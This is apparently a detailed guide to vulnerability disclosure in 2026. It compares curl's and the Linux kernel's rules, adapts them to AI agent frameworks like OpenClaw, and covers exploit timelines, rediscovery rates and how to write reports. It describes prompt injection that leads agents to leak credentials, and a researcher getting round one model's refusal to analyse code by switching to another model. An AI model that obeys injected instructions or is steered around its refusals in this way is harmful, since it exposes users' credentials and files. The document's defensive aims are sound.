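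Stenberg attributes the change to exhaustion. The maintainers could not keep up with the reports, many of which described strange combinations of options that AI tools had tried but no real application would use. He considered dismissing low-severity flaws altogether, but the CVE programme has an appeals process, so if curl refused to give a real vulnerability a CVE number, someone else would assign one.

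He also hopes for better fixes. Whenever the curl project announces vulnerabilities, researchers feed the fixes to AI models to look for gaps and similar mistakes. If they do this while a fix is still under discussion, the project can correct the fix before the release. Linux distributions that include curl can also pick up the fixes earlier.

Stenberg concedes that each report takes as much work in public, and hopes only to share that work among more people. He also accepts that attackers get slightly longer to attack users, so he limits the rule to flaws that are "not terrible".

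Another risk is that someone will mistake a serious flaw for a minor one and post it publicly. Stenberg considers this unlikely because reporters almost never understate their findings, and anyone could already post a flaw by mistake under the old rule. His argument is persuasive for reporters who exaggerate, but less so for those who don't fully understand what they have found. For example, a recent curl vulnerability, CVE-2026-92392, could let a malicious server run code on the computer of someone uploading a file, but an attack needed so many conditions that the most likely result was a crash. Curl usually doesn't treat a crash caused by a malicious server as a security problem, so a reporter who had seen only the crash could reasonably have posted it as an ordinary bug.

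That flaw also shows how much severity ratings depend on judgement. The curl team rated it high, although Stenberg thought an attack would be extremely difficult and curl defines high-severity flaws as not hard to exploit. The team evidently chose that rating because of what a successful attack could do.

### The Linux kernel's rule for bugs found with AI

The Linux kernel's developers decide whether a bug should be reported privately or publicly partly by how it was found. Their private security list had filled with duplicates because reporters could not see what others had already sent. Maintainers spent their time telling people that bugs had been fixed weeks earlier. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*, Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, concluded that AI-found bugs are "pretty much by definition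 not secret".

On 6 May 2026 Torvalds proposed that any security bug found by AI should be public. Willy Tarreau, the kernel developer who was rewriting the guidance, replied that this would help the security team a lot, but he had reservations (Tarreau 2026, *Documentation*). The next day Peter Zijlstra, another developer, suggested allowing people to post code that causes a crash but not a full exploit. Torvalds liked how clear that line was, according to Tarreau's reply. The developers settled on stricter guidance, under which reporters should treat any bug found with AI as public but not post a reproducer, the kernel's term for a proof of concept. They hurried it into version 7.1 in the hope that some reporters would read it (Linux kernel, *Merge tag 'docs-7.1-fixes'*).

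Under one passage of the kernel documentation, the report would go to a public list, while under another, AI assistants were to send the report only to the maintainers and post just the patch. Tarreau's November rewrite, for version 7.4, resolved this inconsistency. The fix and a description go through the public process without any explanation of how to exploit the bug. The report and the reproducer go privately to the maintainers, with a pointer to the public patch. Pogorelec (2026), in *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*, quotes the rationale that keeping such a bug private "would protect nobody". The security team has found that several researchers tend to report the same AI-found bug, often on the same day.

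A public fix also gets better testing. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) explains that several parts of the kernel project run automated tests on patches sent to their public lists, and that an automated reviewer called Sashiko examines them. A fix sent privately misses these checks and then ends up on the public list anyway.

The private list is still for urgent bugs that are easy to exploit and threaten many users. A reporter who can't tell whether a bug qualifies should send it there. The rule is unclear for urgent bugs found with AI. The text from before November made no exception for severity, so reporters had to treat even these bugs as public.

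This rule depends on the claim about rediscovery. A faster public fix helps users if attackers probably have the bug already, but otherwise the patch may show them where to look, even when its description leaves out the exploit. The probes against Madhavapeddy's server came after this kind of public fix. The same risk appeared with Dirty Frag, where Kim had told a closed group about the security impact while fixing the bug in public without mentioning that impact, and an outsider recognised what the change was for.

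curl and the kernel would treat the same discovery differently. A researcher at Anthropic found the curl upload flaw with the company's scanning tool and reported it on 15 September. curl's maintainers kept it private and brought their next release forward by two weeks. Under the kernel's rule they would have posted the fix openly from the start. The kernel's rule also covers more bugs as more researchers use AI, until hardly any are left for the private route.

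Mistakenly making a flaw public can be harmful in a project as large as Linux. *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six Linux flaws became public in October. One came with a working exploit that gave full control of a machine, and the developers had not yet merged a fix.

### How far this applies to agent frameworks

OpenClaw's maintainers still accept private reports, though they have at least as much reason as curl's maintainers to want a lighter workload. The other parts of curl's reasoning apply less well to OpenClaw.

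Most curl reports concern minor flaws, so moving those to GitHub removes over 90% of submissions from the private queue. Curl's rule would have kept 45% of the OpenClaw Gateway advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues studied private, because they were rated high or critical. The rule would therefore probably remove a smaller share of OpenClaw's reports from the private queue, though the comparison is imperfect because curl's figure includes reports that turned out to be invalid.

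A medium rating can also understate the danger more in an agent framework than in curl. curl's medium flaws usually need something else to go wrong first. In an agent framework, that may only require a manipulated model, and an attacker can try to manipulate the model by sending an email or publishing a web page. The OpenClaw flaw that sent the Gateway's credentials to an address chosen by the model had only a medium score. If OpenClaw had copied curl's rule and relied on CVSS, the flaw's details would have gone on a public tracker before users had a fix.

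If severity decides whether a report is private or public, the outcome could depend on the scoring system. OpenClaw's "echo" flaw, for example, is high under version 3 of CVSS but medium under version 4, so a framework using version 3 would keep the report private and one using version 4 would publish it. curl avoids this problem by having people who know the code choose the severity level, and a framework's maintainers could do the same if they have the time.

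A public report also exposes users for longer when a project releases less often. curl normally releases every eight weeks, so a minor flaw can be public for weeks before most users get the fix. A framework that releases every few days would expose its users for less time if they install the updates, but not if the maintainers have a backlog and take weeks to read the report.

Posting a proof of concept for prompt injection on a project's public issue tracker is also risky if the maintainers use an AI agent to read and sort new issues. The proof of concept may consist of text written to take over an agent, and the maintainers' agent could read it.

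A framework's maintainers could still handle a flaw in public if it only causes a nuisance, or if it needs an unusual option and exposes nothing valuable. That would relieve some of the pressure Bressers describes without showing attackers how to reach people's files.

### Choosing a route

If the project has a security policy, the reporter should follow it. Stenberg asks reporters never to bypass a project's chosen method, and a public post to a project that wants private reports can't be withdrawn. For maintainers writing a policy, or a reporter who can't find one, four questions give a reasonable answer:

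1. **Is the flaw already public, or are attackers using it?** If so, fix it in public and tell users how to protect themselves.
2. **How severe is it?** Assume that the model obeys the attacker. If someone whom the trust model doesn't trust could then run commands, read private files or take credentials, report the flaw privately, whatever its score.
3. **How exposed are users?** For a less harmful flaw, keep the report private if outsiders can reach it on an ordinary installation and users can't easily switch off the affected feature. If it affects only a rare setup, a public report is reasonable.
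4. **How easily could someone else find it?** If an ordinary AI scan would turn it up, a severe flaw still starts with a private report, but the maintainers should aim to release a fix within days. For a minor flaw, secrecy is hardly worth the effort.

Reporting privately is safer when in doubt, because publication can't be undone and the maintainers can still publish a private report later. The curl project and the Linux kernel's developers both give this advice to reporters who are unsure.

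Projects disagree most about how to handle severe flaws that are easy to find. The kernel's developers would post the fix immediately if someone found the bug with AI, while curl's maintainers would work on it privately until shortly before the release. Which approach is better depends on how many days an embargo delays attackers, and that may differ between a heavily studied project like the kernel and a small framework.

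People also disagree about how to handle minor flaws. OpenSSF recommends coordinated disclosure for most projects, without curl's exception for low- and medium-severity flaws. Bressers wants more projects to copy that exception because he considers the survival of volunteer maintainers more important than a small extra risk to users. There is less to disagree about for agent frameworks because, under the second question above, any flaw that exposes credentials stays out of the public tracker, even if its severity score is medium.

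Projects disagree on whether a public report should include a proof of concept. Stenberg says every good report should have one, and curl's minor reports are public. The kernel's rule is to keep the proof of concept private whenever the bug could affect security. That rule suits agent frameworks better, because maintainers can request the code privately, and publishing it would give attackers a tested way into users' machines.

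## How much time secrecy buys

Secrecy delays attackers only until they learn about a flaw some other way. They may find it themselves or learn of it from something public, such as a proposed fix or an advisory. After publication, they still need time to build an attack. That delay is easier to measure than the time attackers take to find a flaw themselves, and in several cases from 2026 it was less than a day.

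### The cohttp probes

OSV's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026) gives the project's dates for the file-exposure flaw in cohttp, the OCaml web library. Sapphire Livingstone reported the flaw privately on 11 August 2026. The proposed fix appeared publicly on GitHub on 14 August, and the fixed version came out on 20 August. Madhavapeddy, who helped write the fix, puts the release two days later in his own account.

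He had posted the fix publicly so that more people would review it, which normally takes a few days. Within about ten minutes, his web server received requests containing an encoded form of the characters for "go up one folder", the trick the fix was meant to stop. He concluded that someone was automatically monitoring public code repositories. He thought ten minutes was slow, because one of his own AI agents had written a working exploit in under a minute.

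The probes show that somebody tried this kind of attack on his server at that moment, but they don't show that the sender had read the fix. Scanners have sent encoded folder-climbing requests to web servers for decades, whatever software the servers run, and Madhavapeddy doesn't say how many his server received on an ordinary day. His logs from the week before, or a comparison with servers that don't use cohttp, would help to settle the question. He reports no successful break-in.

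Even if the probes were a coincidence, the fix was public for six days before users could install a release containing it, and many had to wait longer. OSV's *CVE-2026-82481* (2026) dates the CVE record to 29 August, nine days after the release. After that, Debian's *CVE-2026-82481* still listed the cohttp package as vulnerable in every current version of the Linux distribution.

### Two attacks that began with an advisory

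The evidence is stronger for Langflow, the visual editor for AI applications, because researchers watched attackers use the flaw. *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), by the security company Sysdig, describes a critical flaw that let anyone who could reach a Langflow server run code on it without logging in. GitHub published the advisory at 20:05 UTC on 17 March 2026. Sysdig then set up honeypots, which are decoy servers that run the vulnerable software and record attacks. The first attack came at 16:04 UTC the next day, about 20 hours after the advisory.

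Nobody had published a proof of concept, but the advisory named the vulnerable part of the program and explained how an attacker's code got in, which was enough detail to build an attack. The same test came from four internet addresses within 35 minutes, probably sent by one operator with a scanning tool. A few hours later, attackers at other addresses used custom scripts to collect passwords and keys.

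Marimo, a programming notebook for Python, is much less popular than Langflow, but attackers exploited it sooner. Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) records 9 hours and 41 minutes between the advisory on 8 April and the first attack. Again there was no public proof of concept. The attacker later returned and took what looked like cloud credentials in under three minutes. In the first 12 hours another 125 IP addresses scanned or probed the decoys without attacking them, so probes like those in the cohttp case are a poor measure of how many people have a working exploit.

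In both cases the true delay may have been shorter, because Sysdig set up its decoys only after each advisory came out and could not have seen an attack before publication or in the first hours after it. Sysdig also suggests that the attackers used AI to read the advisories. That is possible, but the marimo exploit took only a single connection to an address given in the advisory, and judging by Sysdig's log, a person seems to have carried out the later steps by hand.

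Sysdig sells software that detects such attacks, so it naturally writes about flaws that attackers have exploited. Langflow and marimo are also easy targets, because people run them as servers that a scanner can find. A scanner can't reach an OpenClaw assistant that accepts connections only from its own machine. An attacker would have to get its owner to click a link or its model to read a message, which is slower on a large scale. OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet lack this protection.

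### What "minus seven days" measures

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, publishes an average time-to-exploit, the number of days from a patch's release to the first known attack on the flaw. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that this mean has fallen to minus seven days. Earlier figures are in Duo's *Time-to-Exploit*, CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

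| Period | Mean time-to-exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2020–early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

The mean can be negative because an attack before the patch counts as a negative number of days. Suppose attackers first exploited two flaws 60 and 30 days before their patches, and three others 5, 10 and 40 days after. The total is −35 days, so the mean is −7 days. Yet three of the five flaws had a patch before anyone attacked them, and the median is 5 days after the patch.

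A few extreme cases can therefore change the figure a lot. For 2021 and 2022, Mandiant studied 246 flaws. Seven had no patch, and Mandiant counted the time for those only up to the end of the year. Duo reports that the mean would have been 20 days instead of 32 without this choice.

Mandiant counts only flaws that attackers are known to have used, and most of those are zero-days (97 of the 138 it studied in 2023). An attacker who uses a zero-day has usually found or bought it before any researcher reports it, so often there is no embargo period. The three flaws that Mandiant saw attackers use most in 2025 were all zero-days in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. The figure of minus seven days therefore reflects how often attackers knew about the flaws they used before defenders did. We can't use it to estimate how long a privately reported flaw in an agent framework would stay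 secret. Kutscher doesn't regard the breaches of 2025 as a direct result of AI.

Mandiant's figures for flaws that attackers first used after a patch are more relevant to embargoes. Mandiant counted 41 of these in 2023. According to CPO Magazine, attackers used 12% of them within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. So even before the AI tools of 2026, waiting a month to install a fix was a considerable risk with any flaw that attackers cared about.

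More recent data are less alarming. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers 495 flaws that the security company VulnCheck first learned were being exploited in the first half of 2026. Attacks on 23% of them began on or before the day the CVE record was published, down from 29% in 2025. The median time from the CVE record to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120. About 200 flaws were exploited within 31 days of publication, much the same as in 2024 and 2025, although the number of published flaws had grown sharply.

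The figures of 80 days and minus seven differ partly because VulnCheck counts from the CVE record and reports a median, while Mandiant counts from the patch and reports a mean. Both leave out flaws with no known attacks, which are the great majority. Garrity found 1.4 newly exploited flaws for every 100 new CVE records. But attackers now target AI products too. VulnCheck identified 28 exploited flaws in them during those six months, and its decoys recorded attacks on two Langflow flaws other than the one Sysdig described.

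A maintainer can't tell in advance whether attackers will exploit a flaw in ten hours or never. If attackers can exploit a flaw without logging in and gain control of a server full of credentials, the maintainer should write the advisory assuming that attacks will start the same day.

### What a description is worth to an AI agent

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested how much it helps an AI agent to be told about a flaw. They gave an agent built on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, 15 known flaws to attack. According to Madhavapeddy, it exploited 13 of them (87%) when given the CVE description and one (7%) without it. GPT-3.5, the open models of the time and commercial vulnerability scanners exploited none, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026).

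Fifteen flaws is a small sample, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. In 2024, secrecy kept the agent from knowing where to look, which was what it needed most. The result also helps explain the Langflow and marimo attacks, because both advisories revealed where to look.

Models have since become much better at finding flaws unaided. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) lists some milestones, including 22 flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 found in the Firefox browser and thousands that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found in other software. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) concludes that agents could find, confirm and patch flaws in real software without human help even before the restricted models of 2026. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, later caught up at finding and confirming flaws. If the 2024 experiment were repeated with current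 models, they would probably score much higher without the description, so having it would give a smaller advantage.

Recent tests have mostly given the agent more than a description. *PoCEvolve* (2026) describes a system that writes a proof of concept from the patch. Defenders can use the proof of concept to check whether a fix works. The system cost 3 to 25 cents per flaw attempted. If the upper figure held for OpenClaw, trying all 470 advisories in the study by Suwansathit and colleagues would cost about $117. The same researchers looked at 26,803 CVE records and found that for many flaws the patch was public before any report or advisory, which put users in the same position as cohttp's.

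Extra information doesn't always help. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reported in February that models did well in tests on some known flaws, particularly with detailed guidance. On two others, nearly every model failed regardless of the guidance it received. One was a path traversal flaw, the same general type as cohttp's. Models have improved since February, but these results show that an agent's success with one flaw is weak evidence that it will succeed with another.

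Two other obstacles protect open-source projects less than they protect others. *CyberBinGym* (2026) is a benchmark for building exploits from patched programs without their source code, which requires working out what changed from the compiled files. An attacker who targets an open-source framework can read the change directly. Models also refuse some requests to write exploits, which *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* counts as a practical limit. But when Claude Fable refused to examine the cohttp code, Madhavapeddy switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, which examined it and found several related problems.

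In *Policy and Disclosure*, Project Zero's Silvanovich (2026) now treats the time from patch to exploit as zero, calling this a reasonable but imperfect model of how attackers behave. That is a sensible planning assumption for an open-source agent framework.

### How often others find the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 give the usual estimates of rediscovery, and they differ widely. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, written by Ablon and Bogart for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, uses data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group that developed them. Ablon and Bogart checked which of the underlying flaws other people had since made public. On average, a flaw lasted 6.9 years before becoming public, and other people found and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stock in a year.

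Herr, Schneier and Morris, in *Taking Stock*, counted how often a second person reported a flaw that someone had already reported. In the records of more than 4,300 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, this happened to 15% to 20% of flaws within a year. For Android alone, it happened to about 20% within 90 days.

Some of the difference comes from the data each group had. The RAND exploits came from specialists who wanted flaws that would last, so those flaws were probably harder to find than average. RAND also missed anyone who found the same flaw and kept quiet. Herr and colleagues studied popular software whose makers pay for reports, so many people search the same code at once. OpenClaw, with its hundreds of advisories, is more like Chrome than like a typical volunteer project.

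Both estimates are now probably too low. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, and that reports of severe bugs at least a decade old became several times as common. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year, and thinks several parties are now more likely to find the same flaw.

These figures measure discovery, and the rate of rediscovery can rise as people find more flaws. If a program has 1,000 flaws, all equally easy to find, and two teams each find 50 at random, the second team has a 5% chance of finding any given flaw that the first team found. If better tools let each team find 500, the chance rises to 50%. It may be higher still if both teams point the same model at the same files, because the model will tend to find the same flaws each time. The duplicate reports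 on the Linux kernel's security list are consistent with this, and two people have independently reported the same flaw in OpenClaw.

However, duplicates in a project's inbox come from people who report flaws, while the danger to users comes from those who find flaws and don't report them. Attackers certainly find some on their own. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, within the range of the previous four years. In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google describes the first attacker it has identified with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. But Garrity traced 1,061 published flaws to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had used only 14 of them (1.3%), about the same share as for all flaws.

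*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) offers an explanation for why easier bug discovery hasn't yet produced a matching rise in attacks. Turning a suspected bug into a reliable exploit takes a lot more work, and attackers often have easier options, such as stolen passwords or old, unpatched flaws. The first point is weaker for agent frameworks because many of their flaws, like marimo's, are missing checks that take no special skill to exploit once found.

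### Whether disclosure causes attacks or patches

Economists studied how disclosure affects patching speed in the 2000s and 2010s, when people more often published flaws before a fix was available. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that, at any given moment, a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch after a flaw became public as before. Open-source suppliers released patches faster than makers of closed software.

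*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed through a more limited process. Full disclosure made attacks start earlier and reach more of the possible targets, although it did not change their total number. The effect was larger in periods when many flaws came out at once, perhaps because defenders were already overstretched. This suggests that publishing early is especially risky in 2026, when many flaws are coming out.

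Patches can trigger attacks too. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) used honeypot records to study this. Attacks jumped and then slowly declined when a patch was the first public sign of a flaw, but patches for flaws that were already publicly known reduced attacks.

These studies come from a time when writing an exploit usually took a skilled person days or weeks. The finding that publicity makes vendors fix flaws faster may also apply poorly to agent frameworks. A company worried about its reputation can assign more staff to a fix, but two volunteers with hundreds of open reports may have no extra time.

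### A 90-day secret at different rates

Calculating the chance of rediscovery requires an assumed rate, because the 2017 estimates are old and the 2026 evidence doesn't include a new one. Suppose there is a chance *p* that someone else finds the flaw within *T* days, and that the risk is the same every day. The chance that nobody else has found it after *t* days is then (1 − p)^(t/T). If the rate is 20% a year, the chance that nobody else finds the flaw within 90 days is 0.8^(90/365) = 0.946, so the chance of rediscovery is 5.4%.

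| Assumed rate of rediscovery | Found within 7 days | Within 30 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year (RAND's estimate) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 20% a year (Herr and colleagues' upper figure) | 0.4% | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| 20% in 90 days (their Android figure) | 1.7% | 7.2% | 20% |
| 50% in 30 days (invented) | 15% | 50% | 87.5% |
| 50% in 7 days (invented) | 50% | 95% | over 99.9% |

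At the 2017 rediscovery rates, a flaw was fairly likely to stay secret for 90 days. It would almost certainly be rediscovered within that time at the hypothetical rates, which may be realistic for flaws that an ordinary AI scan can find. If half of such flaws are rediscovered within a month, a flaw still has a good chance of staying secret for a week.

Rediscovery late in an embargo also does less harm than rediscovery at the start, so a useful measure is the number of days on which someone else knows about the flaw and users have no fix. With a constant daily rediscovery rate *λ* and a fix on day *D*, the average number of such days is D − (1 − e^(−λD))/λ. The next table uses the pessimistic assumption that everyone who rediscovers the flaw attacks immediately. For a public report, it uses a delay of one day before attacks begin, roughly as happened with Langflow.

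| Route | Fix after 14 days | Fix after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Private, 20% rediscovered a year | 0.1 days exposed | 2.4 days exposed |
| Private, 50% rediscovered in 30 days | 2 days exposed | 52 days exposed |
| Public | 13 days exposed | 89 days exposed |

If the repair time is the same, a private report is always better here. But publicity may make the maintainers faster. Suppose they would take 90 days to fix a privately reported vulnerability and 14 days to fix a publicly reported one. With rapid rediscovery, the public report leaves users exposed for 13 days instead of 52. At the older rediscovery rate, the public report is worse, leaving them exposed for 13 days instead of 2.4. A private report that the maintainers fix in two weeks is better than any of these, so a quick fix helps more than a long period of secrecy.

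The result also depends on what share of the people who rediscover the flaw are attackers, which nobody knows. If only one in ten is, the 52 days fall to about 9, and the public report loses its advantage even when it speeds up the fix.

Assuming a constant daily risk is also a simplification. Easy flaws are found early and hard ones may last for years, so if a reporter found a flaw in an afternoon with a popular model, someone else is more likely to find it in the first week than an average would suggest. A new model can also change the risk suddenly, when many people run it on the same code. The tables only cover the time until the fix is released, after which both routes leave users with the same patch gap.

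## Sending the report: channels and contents

Maintainers can fix a flaw quickly only if the report reaches someone who can act on it. Projects accept reports through different channels, and more than a third of the AI companies that Piao and colleagues studied had none.

### Where to look for a channel

A reporter can work down this list and stop at the first channel that the project offers:

1. The security policy, in the repository or on the project's website. If it names a channel, the reporter should use that one and ignore the rest of the list.
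2. GitHub's private reporting form, if the project has switched it on.
3. A security.txt file on the project's website.
4. A security email address, which may be in the README file.
5. A bounty platform such as HackerOne, Intigriti or Bugcrowd. Some projects use these platforms to receive reports without paying for them.
6. A coordinator such as CERT/CC.

Before turning to a coordinator, a reporter can try a few less obvious places. OpenSSF's *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures* suggests the disclose.io database of security contacts, the foundation that hosts the project, and companies that build the software into their own products. Projects that issue their own CVE numbers also have a contact in the CVE programme's list of partners.

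Reporting instructions go out of date quickly. In 2024 LangChain sent reporters to huntr, a bounty platform, while an older page for its JavaScript version gives an email address. In February 2026 LangChain's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* told people to follow the instructions in each repository. By November LangChain's documentation directed all open-source reports to Intigriti. The curl project changed its reporting channel three times in 2026. A reporter should therefore check the project's current page instead of relying on a search result or an AI model's training data.

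### How GitHub's private form works

GitHub launched its private vulnerability reporting form in November 2022 as an option for maintainers, according to its *Privately report vulnerabilities to repository maintainers* (2022). Four years later, researchers were using the form "at record scale", according to Evans's *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (2026). Adding a SECURITY.md file does not turn on the form, so a project may have either without the other.

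According to GitHub's *Privately reporting a security vulnerability*, the reporter opens the repository's "Security and quality" tab and clicks "Report a vulnerability". The project's security policy, if it has one, appears above the form. By default the form requires a summary, details, a proof of concept and a statement of impact. The reporter can also tick a box to disclose that AI helped to find the flaw or write the report. GitHub then adds the reporter as a collaborator on the report and lists them for credit. The reporter can create a private copy of the code to work on a fix, but only a maintainer can merge it.

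The maintainers can accept the report, ask questions or close it. Accepting it creates a draft advisory, which stays private until they publish it. The repository's owners, administrators and security managers have access to the draft, as does anyone they add to that advisory, according to GitHub's *Repository security advisories*. The reporter doesn't see the whole discussion, because people who can change the project's code may also write confidential comments, as GitHub's *Managing privately reported security vulnerabilities* explains.

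A private report can still spread further than the reporter expects. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg complained that GitHub emailed the full text of each report to maintainers and gave them no way to stop it. That was one of his reasons for moving curl's reports back to HackerOne after about a month. Reporters should leave valid passwords and other people's data out of a report, even one sent through a private form.

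A private report can go unnoticed. According to GitHub's *Configuring private vulnerability reporting for a repository*, administrators and security managers receive notice of a new report only if they watch the repository and have notifications turned on. If nobody replies, the reporter can post a public note saying that a private report is waiting, without describing the vulnerability.

GitHub began limiting the number of new private vulnerability reports in October 2026. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *GitHub Slams the Brakes on Private Vulnerability Reports*, criticised the company for not disclosing the limits, which it has since published. In 24 hours, one account can send up to 5 reports to a single repository and 25 across GitHub. A repository accepts 10 in total by default, but its maintainers can change that number and exempt reporters they trust.

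Because the limit is combined, two accounts that each send five worthless reports can use up a project's allowance and block someone else's urgent report, possibly for most of a day. A busy project could reach the limit without any abuse. OpenClaw had 1,309 advisories on GitHub, including rejected ones, between 10 January and 30 April 2026, or about 12 a day. Anyone who hits the limit with a serious flaw should try the project's security address. The limits don't affect discussion of reports already sent.

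Automated tools can also skip the form's required fields by submitting reports through GitHub's API, where GitHub enforces custom forms but not the default one. Maintainers who want every bot to supply a proof of concept therefore need to write their own form.

### Asking in public for a private contact

If a project has no policy and no private form, GitHub's *Coordinated disclosure of security vulnerabilities* recommends opening a public issue to ask for a security contact. Everyone can read the issue immediately, so it should contain nothing about the bug. This is enough:

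> Could a maintainer give me a private contact for a security report? GitHub's private vulnerability reporting would also work if you can switch it on.

Naming the affected file or feature would show an attacker where to look. A severity rating combined with a link to the reporter's own copy of the code would do the same if that copy already contains a fix. Madhavapeddy's agents needed only a rough idea of the cohttp flaw to build an exploit.

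GitHub's *Private vulnerability reporting now generally available* (2023) gives an example of arranging a private report through a public issue. Jonathan Gregson found a flaw in JSON5, a widely used data format library, and opened a public issue to contact its maintainer. They first tried another company's reporting service but never heard back. The maintainer then turned on GitHub's private reporting form, which was still in testing, and Gregson sent the report there. The fix triggered more than 11 million alerts to projects that used the library.

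OpenSSF also suggests contacting the most active contributors directly, or telling a security mailing list that you have a private issue for the project. Either way, the details should wait until the right person has replied and agreed on a secure channel.

### What agent projects ask for

Agent projects' policies differ most on where to send reports and which reports the projects refuse. The table covers OpenClaw, its skill registry ClawHub, LangChain's open-source software, and Langfuse, a tool for monitoring applications built on language models.

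| Project and date of policy | Channel | Promised response | Bounty | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | Private report to the affected repository, or email if unsure | None stated | None | Prompt injection, exposure to the public internet, users who distrust each other sharing a Gateway |
| ClawHub, June 2026 | GitHub's private advisories | None stated | None stated | Flaws in the code of other people's skills and plugins |
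| LangChain, seen 5 December 2026 | Intigriti | Validation in 2 working days for critical flaws, 5 for high, 15 for medium and low | None | Prompt injection by itself, insecure settings chosen by the developer, example code, unchecked AI reports |
| Langfuse, undated; response time and exclusions from an older version | Bugcrowd, through the database company ClickHouse | Acknowledgement, typically in 2 business days | Terms on Bugcrowd | Denial of service, unchecked scanner output |

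OpenClaw's February wording excluded prompt injection outright, but its current trust model does not. LangChain's rule is closer to OpenClaw's current one, because prompt injection counts only if an attacker uses it to exploit a real vulnerability in the framework's code. Some LangChain repositories also have a THREAT_MODEL.md file that lists the risks the maintainers have already accepted. Reporters who read it first can avoid reporting one of those risks.

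LangChain's validation times start only after Intigriti has checked the submission. Over the 90 days to early December, the average first response took up to two weeks and the average decision up to three. Those averages combine all severities, so LangChain may have met its two-day target for critical flaws. The programme's page also shows an average payout of $631, so a reporter could easily expect money, but the programme no longer pays.

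### What to put in the report

Stenberg's *Do excellent vulnerability reports* draws on more than a thousand reports to curl. He wants the first paragraph to be a short, human-written explanation of the problem and the harm it causes. He argues that a reporter who can't write that paragraph doesn't understand the flaw well enough to report it.

OpenClaw's February policy requires each report to include a title, a severity assessment, the impact, the affected component, technical reproduction, demonstrated impact, the environment, and advice on a fix. It doesn't define the difference between "impact" and "demonstrated impact", but presumably the first is what an attacker could do and the second is what the reporter made happen. OpenClaw gives lower priority to reports that lack reproduction steps, demonstrated impact, or advice on a fix.

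The version matters because the advisory has to tell users whether they are affected. Stenberg asks reporters to test the latest version, preferably the newest code in the repository, and to find the earliest version with the flaw if they can. He also tells them to check the documentation, since people often report behaviour that curl's manual already describes.

Reproduction steps need more care for an agent framework than for curl. A model may follow a malicious instruction on one attempt and ignore it on the next, so the report should give the model, its settings, the number of attempts, and how many succeeded. If the fault is in the framework, it is better to leave out the model and send the same tool call directly, so that the maintainers get the same result every time. If the steps include text designed to manipulate a model, the reporter should say so at the top of the report, in case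 the maintainers use an agent to read it.

The reporter can demonstrate impact safely by reading a dummy file or capturing a token created for the test. The reporter also needs to check any logs before including them, because an agent's logs may contain private conversations and passwords.

Stenberg says that a proposed patch is valuable even if it gets only 80% of the way to a fix, because it shows the maintainers what the reporter thinks is wrong. Reporters should send the patch through the same private channel as the report. OpenClaw's policy encourages people to help by sending pull requests (proposed code changes), but anyone can read pull requests on a public repository, so one that fixes an unreported flaw also reveals it.

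OpenSSF also suggests including whether attackers are already using the flaw, who else knows about it, and any date that matters to the reporter, such as a conference talk or a disclosure deadline. Reporters should also say how they want the project to credit them. These additions can make a report long, and Stenberg complains about reports that explain everything three times. Reporters can solve this by putting the short explanation first and the supporting material below it, for maintainers who need it.

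Suppose that an invented agent framework called Porter lets its owner invite guests, and promises that guests cannot read the owner's files. A reporter finds that they can. A weak report might begin like this:

> I have discovered a CRITICAL vulnerability in Porter's session architecture. It could allow attackers to compromise the entire system, steal sensitive data and cause severe reputational damage. I strongly recommend immediate action.

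A maintainer can't tell from this what is wrong, who could exploit it, or whether the reporter ever ran Porter. This version is much better:

> In Porter 2.4.1, a guest can read the owner's files. Porter stores file permissions under each conversation's name, and guests can rename their conversations, so a guest who copies the owner's conversation name gets the owner's access. I tried this on a default installation with two accounts of my own, and the guest account opened a test file in the owner's home folder. The bug first appeared in 2.3.0. My patch stores permissions under a fixed ID instead.

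A maintainer can check the claims in the second paragraph in a few minutes. The paragraph also shows that the guest gained access despite Porter's guarantee against it, which makes this a vulnerability. The reporter lets the maintainers judge its severity from the facts instead of calling it critical.

### Flaws found with AI

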